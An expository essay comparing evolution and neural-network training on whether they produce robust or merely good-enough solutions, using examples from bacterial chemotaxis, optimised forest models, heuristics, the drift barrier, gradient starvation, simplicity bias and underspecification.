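# Whether evolution and machine learning produce robust or merely good-enough solutions, and how far to trust the result

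## What it means for an evolved or trained system to be robust

Natural selection and the training of neural networks both search for solutions by keeping whatever worked well in past conditions. Neither process draws on information about the future. A bird's foraging habits reflect winters that its ancestors survived, and an image classifier's settings reflect the pictures that its developers collected. Biologists, engineers and machine-learning researchers have all asked, in different terms, whether such a search produces robust solutions, which keep working when conditions change, or solutions that were merely good enough for the conditions already met.

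### How selection and training work

Organisms of one species differ in their genes because mutation introduces copying errors and sexual reproduction reshuffles the parents' genes. Some of these differences affect how many surviving offspring an organism leaves, which biologists call fitness. Offspring inherit the genes, so variants that leave more descendants become more common. A variant's success depends on how it performs against other existing variants in their current environment, not on how close it comes to an ideal design.

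A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers supply examples, each consisting of an input and the output they want for it, and a loss: a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the wanted one. For a language model the input is a stretch of text and the wanted output is the next word. The usual training method, gradient descent, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss over a batch of examples, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

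w_new = w_old − η × (slope of the average loss at w_old)

Here w stands for the weights and η for the step size. The computer repeats this step many thousands or millions of times, and the final weights are the trained network.

Evolution and machine learning differ in ways that sometimes matter. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas gradient descent calculates which changes should improve the score. Selection acts on a population of competitors, whereas training usually adjusts a single network. But neither process corrects a property that does not affect the score under the conditions encountered, however much it would matter under other conditions.

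The training distribution is the range of cases a system learned from and how often each kind occurred. To test whether a network has learned more than its training examples, developers measure its loss on examples they held back from training. A network with a low loss on these generalises, at least to new cases of the same kind. A low loss is weaker evidence of how the system will perform after a distribution shift, when it meets cases that differ from those that shaped it. These out-of-distribution cases include, for example, a street at night for a classifier trained on daytime photographs.

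Evolved populations have the same problem. *Robustness in a Variable Environment* (Gluck, McNamara and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that arrives about every five years. Mutation steadily erodes old adaptations, so recent conditions shape the population more than distant ones. Just after an El Niño year, the population is better adapted to El Niño than it was before, although the next year will probably be normal. The paper calls this overfitting, the statistical term for fitting a model to the noise in its data as well as the pattern.

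### Satisficing, and two answers to the question

The idea that a search may stop at good enough comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his surroundings clearly and extensively, has stable preferences, and can compute the best action open to him. Simon doubted that real people or animals come near this. He proposed that they satisfice, which means they look at options one after another and take the first that meets a set standard. Someone who sells a house to the first bidder above a price fixed in advance is satisficing. Simon thought that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not generally optimise. In his Nobel lecture, he remarked that economists satisfice too, because they accept theories that are realistic "enough" even as they insist that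 businessmen maximise.

An evolving species is good enough when further improvement would make no noticeable difference to reproduction. Nobody sets this threshold. A network is good enough when the remaining loss is too small to change the weights much. Under these definitions, there are two proposed answers to whether evolution and machine learning produce robust or merely good-enough solutions.

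The hopeful view is that a search required to score well across enough varied cases will find a mechanism that fits how those cases work, because any narrower rule fails on some of them and scores lower. The sceptical view is that the pressure to improve ends once a rule scores well enough, and that this rule is often a shortcut, a simple rule based on a cue that accompanies the right answer only in training conditions. Both views seem plausible, and which one holds for a given system depends a good deal on what the search covered, and also on what "robust" is taken to mean.

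### Robust to what?

*On the Complexity of Engineered Systems and Its Effect on Protocol Deployment*, a paper on network engineering, defines a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a set of perturbations, up to some limit. A claim that a system is robust can therefore be checked only if it names the property, the perturbations and the limit. Gluck and colleagues give the example of the old air-cooled Volkswagen engine, which started more reliably in the cold than its water-cooled competitors. This is robustness of one property (starting) to one kind of change (temperature), and it doesn't show how well the engine ran on bad fuel.

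Gluck and colleagues also imagine a forager whose surroundings vary along a single scale. One fixed policy does extremely well at one point but fails completely a short distance away. Another does tolerably over most of the range but poorly where the first excels. They decline to say which is better, because that depends on how often each kind of surroundings occurs and whether a single failure is fatal.

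Two formulas make the choice explicit. Write f for the system, x for an input, y for the right output, and ℓ for the loss. The average loss under a new distribution Q is

R(f, Q) = the mean of ℓ(f(x), y) when the cases (x, y) come from Q

and the worst-case loss over a set S of distributions is

W(f, S) = the largest value of R(f, Q) for any Q in S.

A numerical example from Gluck and colleagues shows that the two measures can give different results. A bird lays either one egg or two. The chicks' calls attract predators, and two chicks make more noise. If a predator is nearby, it finds a one-egg nest with probability 0.1 and a two-egg nest with probability 0.9, and it eats everything in the nest. Without a predator, every egg yields a grown chick. The loss is two minus the number of surviving offspring.

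| | One egg | Two eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with a predator about | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| Loss with no predator | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Average loss, predator present half the time | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Average loss, predator present four times in five | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| Worst case over all predator frequencies | 1.10 | 1.80 |

When predators are present half the time, laying two eggs does better than laying one on average but worse in the worst case. One egg does better on average once predators are present more than about 59 per cent of the time, so a fairly small increase would make two eggs the worse habit for a population shaped at 50 per cent. The worst-case ranking can also change, because it depends on which distributions belong to S. If predators are always present between 40 and 55 per cent of the time, the worst case is 0.99 for two eggs and 1.055 for one, and two eggs do better on both measures.

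Gluck and colleagues argue that the measure natural selection follows depends on how successes combine. When each nest's fate is independent of the others, selection favours the higher average, so it favours laying two eggs, even though that does badly whenever a predator turns up. A small bird in winter, however, can store little fat and must find enough food every day. Its chance of reaching spring is the product of its chances on each day, so one day with a near-zero chance makes the whole product near zero. The same arithmetic applies to an annual plant whose seedlings all die in a bad year. Germinating every seed at once gives the highest average number of descendants per year, but the first bad year wipes out any line that does it, while plants that keep some seeds dormant persist. Selection therefore produces robustness to some disturbances and not others, even within one species.

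Robustness also makes a system perform less well when nothing goes wrong. An aircraft with a second hydraulic system survives the loss of the first, but it is heavier and turns less well. Over many stable years, organisms without comparable safeguards slowly outcompete those that have them.

### Bacterial chemotaxis

Biologists have traced at least one case of evolved robustness to its mechanism. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight run, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, the cell tumbles less often, so it tends to keep moving towards the source. This steering by chemical cues is called chemotaxis. If the concentration then holds steady, the tumbling frequency gradually returns to its earlier level, whatever the new concentration is. Biologists call this return adaptation,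 in a sense unrelated to evolution, and it leaves the cell ready to respond to the next change.

When the concentration of an attractant changes, a bacterium changes how often it tumbles, but the frequency can then return exactly to its earlier level. Earlier models could reproduce this return only if the reaction rates had precisely matched values. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed that the exact return results from how the network's reactions are connected and hardly depends on their rates.

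Receptors on the cell switch between an active and an inactive state, and the active ones send the signal to tumble. Attractant makes a receptor less likely to be active. An enzyme named CheR attaches small chemical tags (methyl groups) to receptors, which makes them more likely to be active, and an enzyme named CheB takes the tags off. The model needs two assumptions about these enzymes. CheR works at a constant rate, and CheB removes tags only from receptors that are active at that moment. With A for the number of active receptors and M for the number of tagged ones, a simplified form of the model reads

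rate of change of M = V_R − V_B × A / (K + A)

where V_R is the constant rate of tagging, V_B the maximum rate of removal, and K the activity at which removal runs at half its maximum. Tagging and removal balance when

A = K × V_R / (V_B − V_R).

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this expression, so it does not change the balance point. When attractant arrives, activity falls at once. With fewer active receptors to act on, CheB removes tags more slowly, while CheR keeps adding them at the same rate. Tags build up and raise activity until it returns to the balance point.

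Changing the amount of an enzyme changes the cell's resting activity, but the cell still returns exactly to its new resting level after each stimulus. With K = 1, V_R = 1 and V_B = 3, the resting activity is 0.5. Doubling the amount of CheR raises V_R to 2 and the resting activity to 2, four times as high. If tagging outpaces the fastest possible removal, however, there is no level at which the two balance. A strong enough stimulus can also exhaust the cell's ability to correct for it, because the cell has only so many receptors to tag.

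In the fuller model, Barkai and Leibler changed every parameter at random by a factor of two, and more than 80 per cent of the altered systems stayed within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. The time these systems took to adapt varied widely.

Two years later Barkai, Leibler and two colleagues tested the prediction in living cells. They deleted the gene for CheR, put it back in a form whose output they could set, and so varied the amount of the enzyme about a hundredfold, up to some 50 times the normal level. Then they added aspartate and filmed the cells swimming. Their measure of precision was the steady tumbling frequency of unstimulated cells divided by that of stimulated cells after adaptation, so that 1 means an exact return. Between 0.4 and 6 times the normal amount of CheR, the time to adapt fell from 23 minutes to about one, and the resting tumbling frequency roughly tripled. Precision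 stayed at 1, within experimental error, over the full range. They did the same with other proteins in the network:

| Protein changed | Amount (normal = 1) | Tumbles per second at rest | Minutes to adapt | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB (removes tags) | 0.4 | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB | 12 | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| CheY (carries the tumble signal) | 0.2 | 0.24 | 11 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |
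| CheZ (switches that signal off) | 0 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 ± 0.14 |
| Six of the proteins together | 5 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

Cells with no CheR neither tumbled nor adapted to attractant, so adaptation is robust to changes in the amount of the enzyme but not to its absence. The group also tried a mutant CheB that lacks the part through which active receptors normally speed it up. Many biologists had thought this feedback was responsible for exact adaptation. The mutant cells adapted anyway (precision 0.90 ± 0.13), which supports the idea that exact adaptation depends on CheB's preference for active receptors.

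Selection may have made the precision of adaptation robust, while letting its speed and the resting tumbling frequency vary, because navigation depends on precision. Mutants that adapt only partially are very poor at moving up a gradient, even when their resting tumbling frequency is close to normal, whereas strains with unusual tumbling frequencies and normal adaptation do about as well as ordinary ones. The experimenters found this explanation appealing, but they allowed that exact adaptation might be a side effect of something else that selection favoured, such as the way the network amplifies weak signals.

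Even this adaptation is exact only over a limited range of attractant levels. In later measurements, cells with a single type of receptor adapted imprecisely at levels as low as 10 micromolar. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare in cells and that a near-perfect version "might be good enough". If so, the textbook example of a robust mechanism is itself a good-enough solution. The cell returns close enough to its resting level, and continues to do so across very large changes in its own chemistry.

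### Tuned for the expected disturbance

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle described a model in which careful optimisation produces both robustness and fragility, a condition they named highly optimised tolerance. Their model gives a reason to doubt what chemotaxis might suggest, that a robust system is simply a well-made one.

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* uses a toy forest on a grid as its example. Each square holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands somewhere, more often in some places than in others, and burns the whole connected clump of trees it hits. The yield is the average share of the grid still covered by trees afterwards. If trees are placed at random, yield rises with planting density up to a critical point and then collapses, because the clumps join up and one spark burns most of the forest. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees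 one at a time, always at the spot that most improved the expected yield. On a 32 by 32 grid, this gave yields above 0.9 at densities where a random forest would burn down. The resulting forests consist of compact blocks separated by firebreaks, which are closer together where sparks are frequent.

Such a forest copes very well with the sparks it was designed for. But one tree growing in a firebreak lets fire spread to the next block, and a change in where the sparks fall does more general damage. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved a continuous version of the model and found that, in two dimensions, the best block size is proportional to p^(−2/3), where p is the local frequency of sparks. Blocks are therefore four times as large where sparks are eight times rarer. This is sensible while sparks stay rare there, but if they become common,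 each one starts a fire four times the size of those in the well-protected region. A randomly planted forest lacks this weakness because it was never fitted to any pattern of sparks, but it performs badly under all of them.

In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) tested whether blind selection ends up in the same place as deliberate optimisation. They bred a population of 1,000 small simulated forests by mutation and selection, with sparks falling mostly in the upper left corner. They scored half of the starting forests, the "hares", on the single spark of each generation, and the other half, the "tortoises", on their average yield over all possible sparks. Any forest whose yield dropped below 0.4 died, and each type kept a protected reserve of 50.

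Both the hares and the tortoises evolved firebreaks, but the hares lost theirs in regions where sparks seldom fell. This let them grow denser and usually score higher, and for long stretches they held nearly all of the places. When a spark landed in the lower right corner, the hares crashed to their reserve of 50 and the tortoises multiplied, until the hares eventually took over again. The model is a severe abstraction of biology, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, but its lesson applies to any trained system. The hares were fragile because of how the simulation scored them. Selection worked well on the events it sampled, but nearly all of those samples lacked the rare event.

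A system can be protected against rare, large losses without greatly reducing its average yield. Newman and colleagues changed the goal so that large losses counted disproportionately. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 under a fairly strong aversion to large losses and to 0.888 under a stronger one, and total losses no longer occurred. They warn that the reduction could be larger in other models. They also expected forests designed this way to withstand design flaws and changed spark patterns better, but did not test this. Random sparks are also a milder test than adversarial inputs, which someone chooses because they make the system fail.

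### When a simple rule is nearly the best one

Research on visual search suggests that good-enough solutions need not be fragile and that robustness need not require something elaborate. In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules*, Zhang and Geisler (2025) showed four people a screen with 19 patches of visual noise for a quarter of a second. In half of the trials, one patch contained a faint striped target. The observers had to click on its location or report that there was none.

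The best possible rule for this task is known. Let R_k be the strength of the evidence from location k on a given trial, d_k how detectable the target is there (high at the centre of gaze, low at the edge), and p_k the prior probability that the target is there. The ideal observer picks the location with the largest value of

ln p_k + d_k × R_k − ½ d_k²

and reports "absent" if the prior probability of no target, put through the same formula with d = 0, gives a larger value still. This requires 19 detectabilities and 19 probabilities. Outside the laboratory the detectabilities change with every movement of the eyes, because the background changes. Zhang and Geisler thought it implausible that a brain computes all this.

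It hardly needs to. They tried a rule that treats every location as equally detectable. With equal probabilities as well, the formula then shrinks to something very plain: find the location with the strongest evidence, and report it if the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold. In simulations this crude rule came out almost level with the ideal one, whether detectability fell off steeply or gently away from the centre of gaze, whether the target was faint or clear, and even when detectability varied at random from trial to trial. It worked equally well with 7, 61 and 91 locations. (The human observers did slightly better than the supposed optimum. Zhang and Geisler put this down, tentatively, to neural noise shared between locations, which the calculation of the optimum had left out.)

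This heuristic, a rule that works without computing the full answer, is both good enough and robust over a wide and clearly stated range of conditions. Zhang and Geisler add that evolution should find such a rule more easily than the full calculation. They also report that its accuracy can suffer badly if it gives weight to large regions where the target cannot appear or cannot be seen, or if it ignores regions where the target might be. The rule needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how often no target is present. It also depends on an earlier stage of vision that adjusts signals for local contrast, and without that stage it does much worse on uneven backgrounds.

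The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can beat a complex one on new cases. In *Embodied Heuristics* (2021), he cites the investment rule 1/N, which divides money equally among N assets. In actual stock markets, it has been able to outperform the mean-variance portfolio, a method that won its inventor a Nobel prize. This is probably because mean-variance investing has to estimate so much from a limited record of past prices. For 50 assets, it needs 50 expected returns and 1,275 variances and covariances, and errors in those estimates affect the portfolio. The 1/N rule estimates nothing, so it cannot overfit. It also ignores any real pattern in the record, but it can still do better when the record is short and the market is unstable.

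Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational to the degree that it reaches a given goal in a given environment, so he does not claim that simple rules win everywhere. He borrows Simon's comparison of mind and environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, neither of which explains the cutting alone. For instance, a scout of the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* judges the floor area of a possible nest by walking about in it at random, leaving a scent trail, and counting on a second visit how often it crosses that trail. The rule suits an animal that can lay and recognise a trail. In a site half the size, the ant crosses its trail 1.96 times as often, very nearly the factor of two that geometry predicts.

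Someone or something must still choose the right rule for each environment. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2014) argues in *Cognitive success* that no method of learning from experience is best in all environments, and that creatures that must reason while their environment changes therefore pose a dilemma for ecological rationality. A rule fitted to one environment does not show when that environment has gone. Noticing the change and switching rules requires judging which environment one is now in, and this judgement is itself an inference from limited experience, open to the same errors. Schurz proposes a dual account, which keeps the locally adapted rules but adds some general methods of reasoning that can also be justified by their success.

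The objection seems right to me, but it matters less for some rules than for others. The equal-detectability rule in visual search doesn't need replacing across a very broad range of scenes, so the choice rarely comes up. The objection matters more for the 1/N rule, because an investor with a long record from a stable market might do better to use that record, and the rule includes no way to tell when this is the case.

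## Ask what selection or training stopped rewarding

Selection and training both stop improving a rule once it is good enough, so anyone judging a learned system needs to know which of its abilities were still under pressure to improve when the process ended.

### The drift barrier

Chance affects which genes persist in a finite population. An animal with a slightly better enzyme may drown before it breeds, while a neighbour with a worse one leaves six offspring. Biologists call the resulting random changes in gene frequency genetic drift. Drift is stronger in small populations, just as the share of heads is usually further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand.

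Lynch (2012), in *The Population-genetic Environment*, described a limit that genetic drift places on how accurately cells can copy their DNA, and later stated this limit, called the drift barrier, for traits in general. Selection cannot sustain a further improvement once its advantage falls below 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which drift would be equally strong.

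The figure 1/(2N) comes from counting gene copies. N individuals with two copies of each gene carry 2N copies, so a new mutation that doesn't affect fitness has a 1 in 2N chance of eventually replacing all the others. By the standard formula, a mutation whose advantage is exactly 1/(2N) has about 2.3 times that chance. With a tenth of that advantage, it has only 1.1 times the chance, and it spreads or disappears almost as if it had no effect. The barrier is therefore gradual, with chance playing a larger role as the advantage shrinks.

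Lynch's example is a series of ever better versions of a gene, numbered n, with fitness 1 − e^(−0.1n). Moving from one version to the next adds

(1 − e^(−0.1)) × e^(−0.1n) ≈ 0.095 × e^(−0.1n).

| Version n | Fitness | Gain from the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 20 | 0.865 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.00064 |
| 76 | 0.9995 | 0.000048 |
| 122 | 0.999995 | 0.00000048 |

For a population of 10,000 the barrier is 0.00005, and progress stalls near step 76. For a population of 1,000,000 it is 0.0000005, and progress stalls near step 122. The larger population's 46 extra steps together add only about 0.0005 to fitness. Both populations are good enough for the conditions that defined fitness. If conditions changed so that the extra steps mattered, the larger population would have an advantage, although selection never favoured the steps for that purpose.

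Mutations damage a well-working gene more often than they improve it, and near the barrier selection does not reliably remove slight damage, so populations do not sit exactly at the barrier. In Lynch's calculations, a population ends up spread over a range of versions of the gene, where damage from mutation balances the remaining effect of selection.

Lynch also simulated a cell that gains a second layer of error correction. Errors fell sharply at first. But selection acts on the combined error rate, which was now far lower than the barrier requires, so small defects in either layer no longer mattered much and began to accumulate. Both layers slowly got worse until the total error rate was back where it had started. The cell then had two mediocre layers instead of one good one, and more parts that a mutation could break. A backup system is therefore weak evidence of extra reliability if selection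 has had time to relax on everything it covers.

### Evidence from mutation rates

Lynch tested the idea on the mutation rate. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA until the benefit of a further improvement drops below the barrier. Species with larger populations should therefore have lower mutation rates, and broadly they do. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* describes a roughly inverse relation between mutation rate and effective population size, which varies a thousandfold across the tree of life. The human rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per site in the genome per generation, while that of the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* is about 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

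The same pattern appears within a single cell. The enzymes that copy whole genomes are very accurate, while those used only for small repairs make many more errors. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, errors in copying DNA into short-lived RNA messages are about 2,500 times as frequent as mutations. Selection favors accuracy much less strongly in these messages because a faulty one soon disappears, whereas a mutation passes to the offspring. Enzymes in side branches of metabolism are about 30 times less efficient on average than those in its central pathways.

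The comparison between species is hard to interpret because species with small populations also tend to be large-bodied, long-lived and slow to breed, and any of these traits might affect mutation. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, report evidence on both sides. A study of 55 vertebrate species found the predicted negative correlation between population size and mutation rate, even after allowing for shared ancestry. But in 2026 Weinstein and Roy separated the influences statistically and found that generation time affected both population size and mutation rate, while population size had no independent effect. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* concludes that the theory fits the large gap between single-celled organisms and vertebrates but less clearly explains differences among mammals. According to Baehr and Call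 (2026), in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, coding genome size, body mass, generation time and temperature could together account for more than 90 per cent of the variation.

A yeast experiment challenges this idea more directly. If a species is at the drift barrier, random mutations should nearly always make its DNA copying less accurate, and large improvements should be rare. In *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, Liu and Zhang (2021) kept 96 lines of yeast for about 1,500 generations, repeatedly restarting each from a single cell so that selection had almost no influence. They had removed a DNA repair gene to make mutations accumulate faster, and they put it back before measuring mutation rates. Of the 44 lines in their main comparison, 19 had a significantly higher mutation rate than the ancestor and 13 had a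 significantly lower one. In ten of those 13, the rate had fallen by at least half.

Liu and Zhang also estimated the barrier itself. Yeast has about 0.0017 mutations per functional genome per generation, over 3,000 times the estimated barrier. The human rate is 2.9, compared with an estimated barrier of 0.15. They conclude that selection opposes both increases and decreases from an intermediate rate. It might oppose decreases because more accurate copying takes time and energy, or because new mutations help populations adapt.

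Neither explanation is secure. Lafond and colleagues find well-supported evidence for a cost of accuracy only in RNA viruses. Extra mutations do harm immediately but help adaptation only much later, and *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* concludes that selection does not reach the rate that is best for a population in the long run. The drift barrier is still a sound limit on what selection can achieve, but the yeast results cast doubt on whether real traits reach it. If they do not, improvement stops even earlier than Lynch's arithmetic implies.

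### History and competition

Evolution can also stop at a poor design because every intermediate step has to work. The biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer who uses whatever is at hand. The usual example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which runs from the brain down into the chest, loops round a large artery and returns to the voice box, a detour of several metres in a giraffe.

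In *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015) found a case in which fiercer competition lowered the stopping point instead of raising it. They simulated a population of 1,024 agents, each choosing between two urns. An agent knew its own urn's average value, between 1 and 4, but could learn about the other urn only by drawing up to 100 noisy samples before choosing. Inherited numbers set its chances of keeping its urn, drawing again or taking the other one. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring.

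In the mildest version, each agent chose alone and competed only through its number of offspring. The evolved agents drew many samples, and drew more when the samples were noisier. They earned 3.12 on average, close to the best possible 3.125. In an intermediate version, two agents sampled the same third urn, and the first to decide ended the game. The agents that evolved in this version drew fewer samples and earned 3.01. In the extreme version, each agent could take its opponent's urn and leave its own behind. Every evolved strategy decided after a single sample, however noisy, and earned 2.49, slightly less than the 2.5 earned by choosing at random.

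That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a strategy plays against itself, the two agents divide the two urns between them and must average 2.5 whatever they do. The better evidence is that the agents stopped adjusting to noise, and that they chose no better than randomly generated strategies when playing against them. Hintze and colleagues stress that the one-sample strategy was optimal for its environment. Selection was as strong as ever, but it rewarded speed, because an agent that paused for a second sample risked losing the better urn.

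### Gradient starvation

In a neural network the pressure to improve comes from the slope of the loss, and for common choices of loss this slope shrinks as the network succeeds. Take a network that sorts inputs into two classes. Write the right answer y as +1 or −1 and the network's output as f, so that the sign of f gives its answer and the size of f its confidence. The margin m = y × f is positive when the answer is right. The usual loss, the logistic loss, is

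ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

Gradient descent changes each weight w according to the slope of this loss, which is a product of two factors:

slope of ℓ in w = −1/(1 + e^m) × (slope of m in w).

The first factor shrinks the whole signal as the network handles the case better. Ignoring its sign, this factor is 0.5 at m = 0, about 0.12 at m = 2 and about 0.007 at m = 5. At m = −5, where the network gets the case badly wrong, the signal keeps 99 per cent of its size. The second factor is the effect that changing the weight would have on this case.

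The scaling applies to every weight, including those that carry a different and perhaps better cue. Suppose a simple network adds up two cues, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both always point to the right answer, but the first is three times as strong. If training starts from zero and takes small steps, w₁ stays three times as large as w₂, so the first cue contributes nine times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 5, 4.5 of it comes from the first cue and 0.5 from the second. With the second cue alone, the same amount of training would have raised its contribution to about 2.6. If the first cue later reverses while the second stays reliable, the margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4, and the network is confidently wrong.

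Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified model of very wide networks with two linked features, then looked for it in ordinary networks.

Their smallest experiment trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. Then they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just pass between the classes, with a gap of 0.1. The network now used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Its training loss was almost zero. Longer training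 did not bring the curve back, and neither did a different optimiser, a different architecture or several standard methods for preventing overfitting.

A second experiment trained a network to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, using pictures coloured red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training pictures but only 10 per cent of the test pictures. The network scored 91.1 per cent in training and 23.7 per cent in the test, much worse than guessing. A network trained on grey versions scored 73.0 per cent.

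Starvation is only part of the explanation here. A quarter of the pictures had wrong labels by design, so the shape of the digit could predict the label at most 75 per cent of the time. Colour was a more accurate cue in the training set, so the loss rewarded the network for relying on it.

Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero training loss by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. They think the problem is that a network that learns the arrows then stops learning chess, even though the same book could have taught it chess too. They add that starvation can be useful when the strong cue remains valid, because ignoring the weaker cues protects the network from fitting noise.

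### How far the parallel goes

Gradient starvation resembles the drift barrier in that the pressure to improve shrinks exponentially. In Lynch's example, the reward for the next step shrinks as e^(−0.1n), and in the logistic loss, the gradient from a well-classified example shrinks roughly as e^(−m). In both cases, a system can be far from the best possible design and still be under almost no pressure to change.

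But the drift barrier is the point where random drift overwhelms selection, and the gradient has no such threshold. It becomes very small without reaching zero, so training continues very slowly. In the two-cue example, reaching a margin of 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. A larger population moves the drift barrier, but longer training does little for a starved feature, which keeps its one-tenth share of the margin.

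The drift barrier also concerns a single trait whose further improvements bring too little benefit for selection to favor them. A starved feature, by contrast, may still have much to contribute, but it gets no training signal because another feature already produces the right answers. The closer biological counterpart is Lynch's cell with two layers of error correction, where success in one layer removes the selection pressure on the other. Even there, mutation degrades the neglected layer, while a neglected weight in a network stays the same unless the developers have added a penalty that shrinks weights.

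In gradient descent, most of the training signal comes from the cases the network still gets wrong. A few exceptions to a shortcut can therefore influence training out of proportion to their number. This is one reason varied training data can help, though a large network may instead memorise a handful of exceptions.

### Which solution comes first

If improvement slows once something works, the order in which a search finds solutions matters a great deal. The physicist Ard Louis and his co-authors have argued that both evolution and neural networks tend to find simple solutions first. This tendency, which they call simplicity bias, does not depend on simple solutions being better.

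Suppose a gene sequence is a string of bits, and a certain body part develops whenever k of those bits have particular values, whatever the others are. Then a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences produce that part. A design that needs ten fewer specified bits arises from 1,024 times as many sequences. Mutation will usually produce it long before the more elaborate alternative, and selection can act only on what has appeared. Louis and his co-authors found this pattern in the shapes of RNA molecules and protein clusters, where simple and symmetrical forms are far more common than they would be if every possible shape were equally likely.

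They found the same bias in untrained networks. A network with seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible rules for answering yes or no to each combination. When the weights are random, the network computes simple rules, such as always answering yes, vastly more often than if every rule were equally likely. Training therefore starts with a bias toward simple rules.

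That helps when the simple solution also holds outside the training set. The simple rule for a falling ball is the law of motion, which holds everywhere, but the simple rule for the coloured digits is "red means low", which holds only in the training set.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which one a network will adopt. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts poorly:

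total cost = L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule, N now stands for the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example. A longer rule with a smaller D becomes the cheaper choice once N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

For example, suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and D = 0.3, and a robust rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1. Suppose a third rule, which recognises where each picture came from and exploits the peculiarities of each source, has L = 10,000 and D = 0.

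| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Source-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 6,100 | **3,000** | 10,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,100 | 21,000 | **10,000** |

Simplicity bias favours the shortcut up to 4,500 examples, the robust rule from there to 90,000, and the source-specific rule beyond that, which may fail on pictures from a new source. Adding more data of the same kind therefore leads to a better rule at first, but to a worse one past 90,000 examples.

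Marty and colleagues tested this on digits that carried both a colour and a small watermark, drawn from a bank of patterns that differed between sources. They trained networks on different amounts of data, then shuffled the features one at a time and recorded the loss of accuracy to find which feature each network relied on. Across their settings, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. A larger bank of watermarks, which takes longer to learn, delayed the switch to watermarks as predicted. However, real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. The theory also assumes that each rule uses separate features, which is seldom true outside such a benchmark. "Simple" here means quick to learn for a given kind of network, so measuring simplicity requires training that kind of network first.

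The amount of data alone may not determine whether a network learns a shortcut or the correct feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) look at the randomness in training in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They model each training example as a player in a game with two strategies. One strengthens the part of the network that uses the shortcut, and the other strengthens the part that uses the correct feature. The payoff is how much the loss on that example falls. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, as they do in models of animal evolution.

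The game can settle with every example relying on the correct feature or every example relying on the shortcut. Both outcomes are stable because an example gains most when it pulls the weights in the same direction as the others. Networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, which usually gives shortcuts an early lead. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, training on the full data set at every step favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the correct feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, the shortcut, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

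The proof covers only networks that already contain two separate parts, one for each feature, and data in which every example carries exactly one shortcut and one correct feature. It also uses squared error instead of the logistic loss. The work adds to the compression account a reason to expect two networks with the same data to end up with different rules when their developers run the training differently.

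### Equal scores, different systems

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out test cases but behave differently once conditions change. Since test scores don't distinguish these networks, which one training produces depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights.

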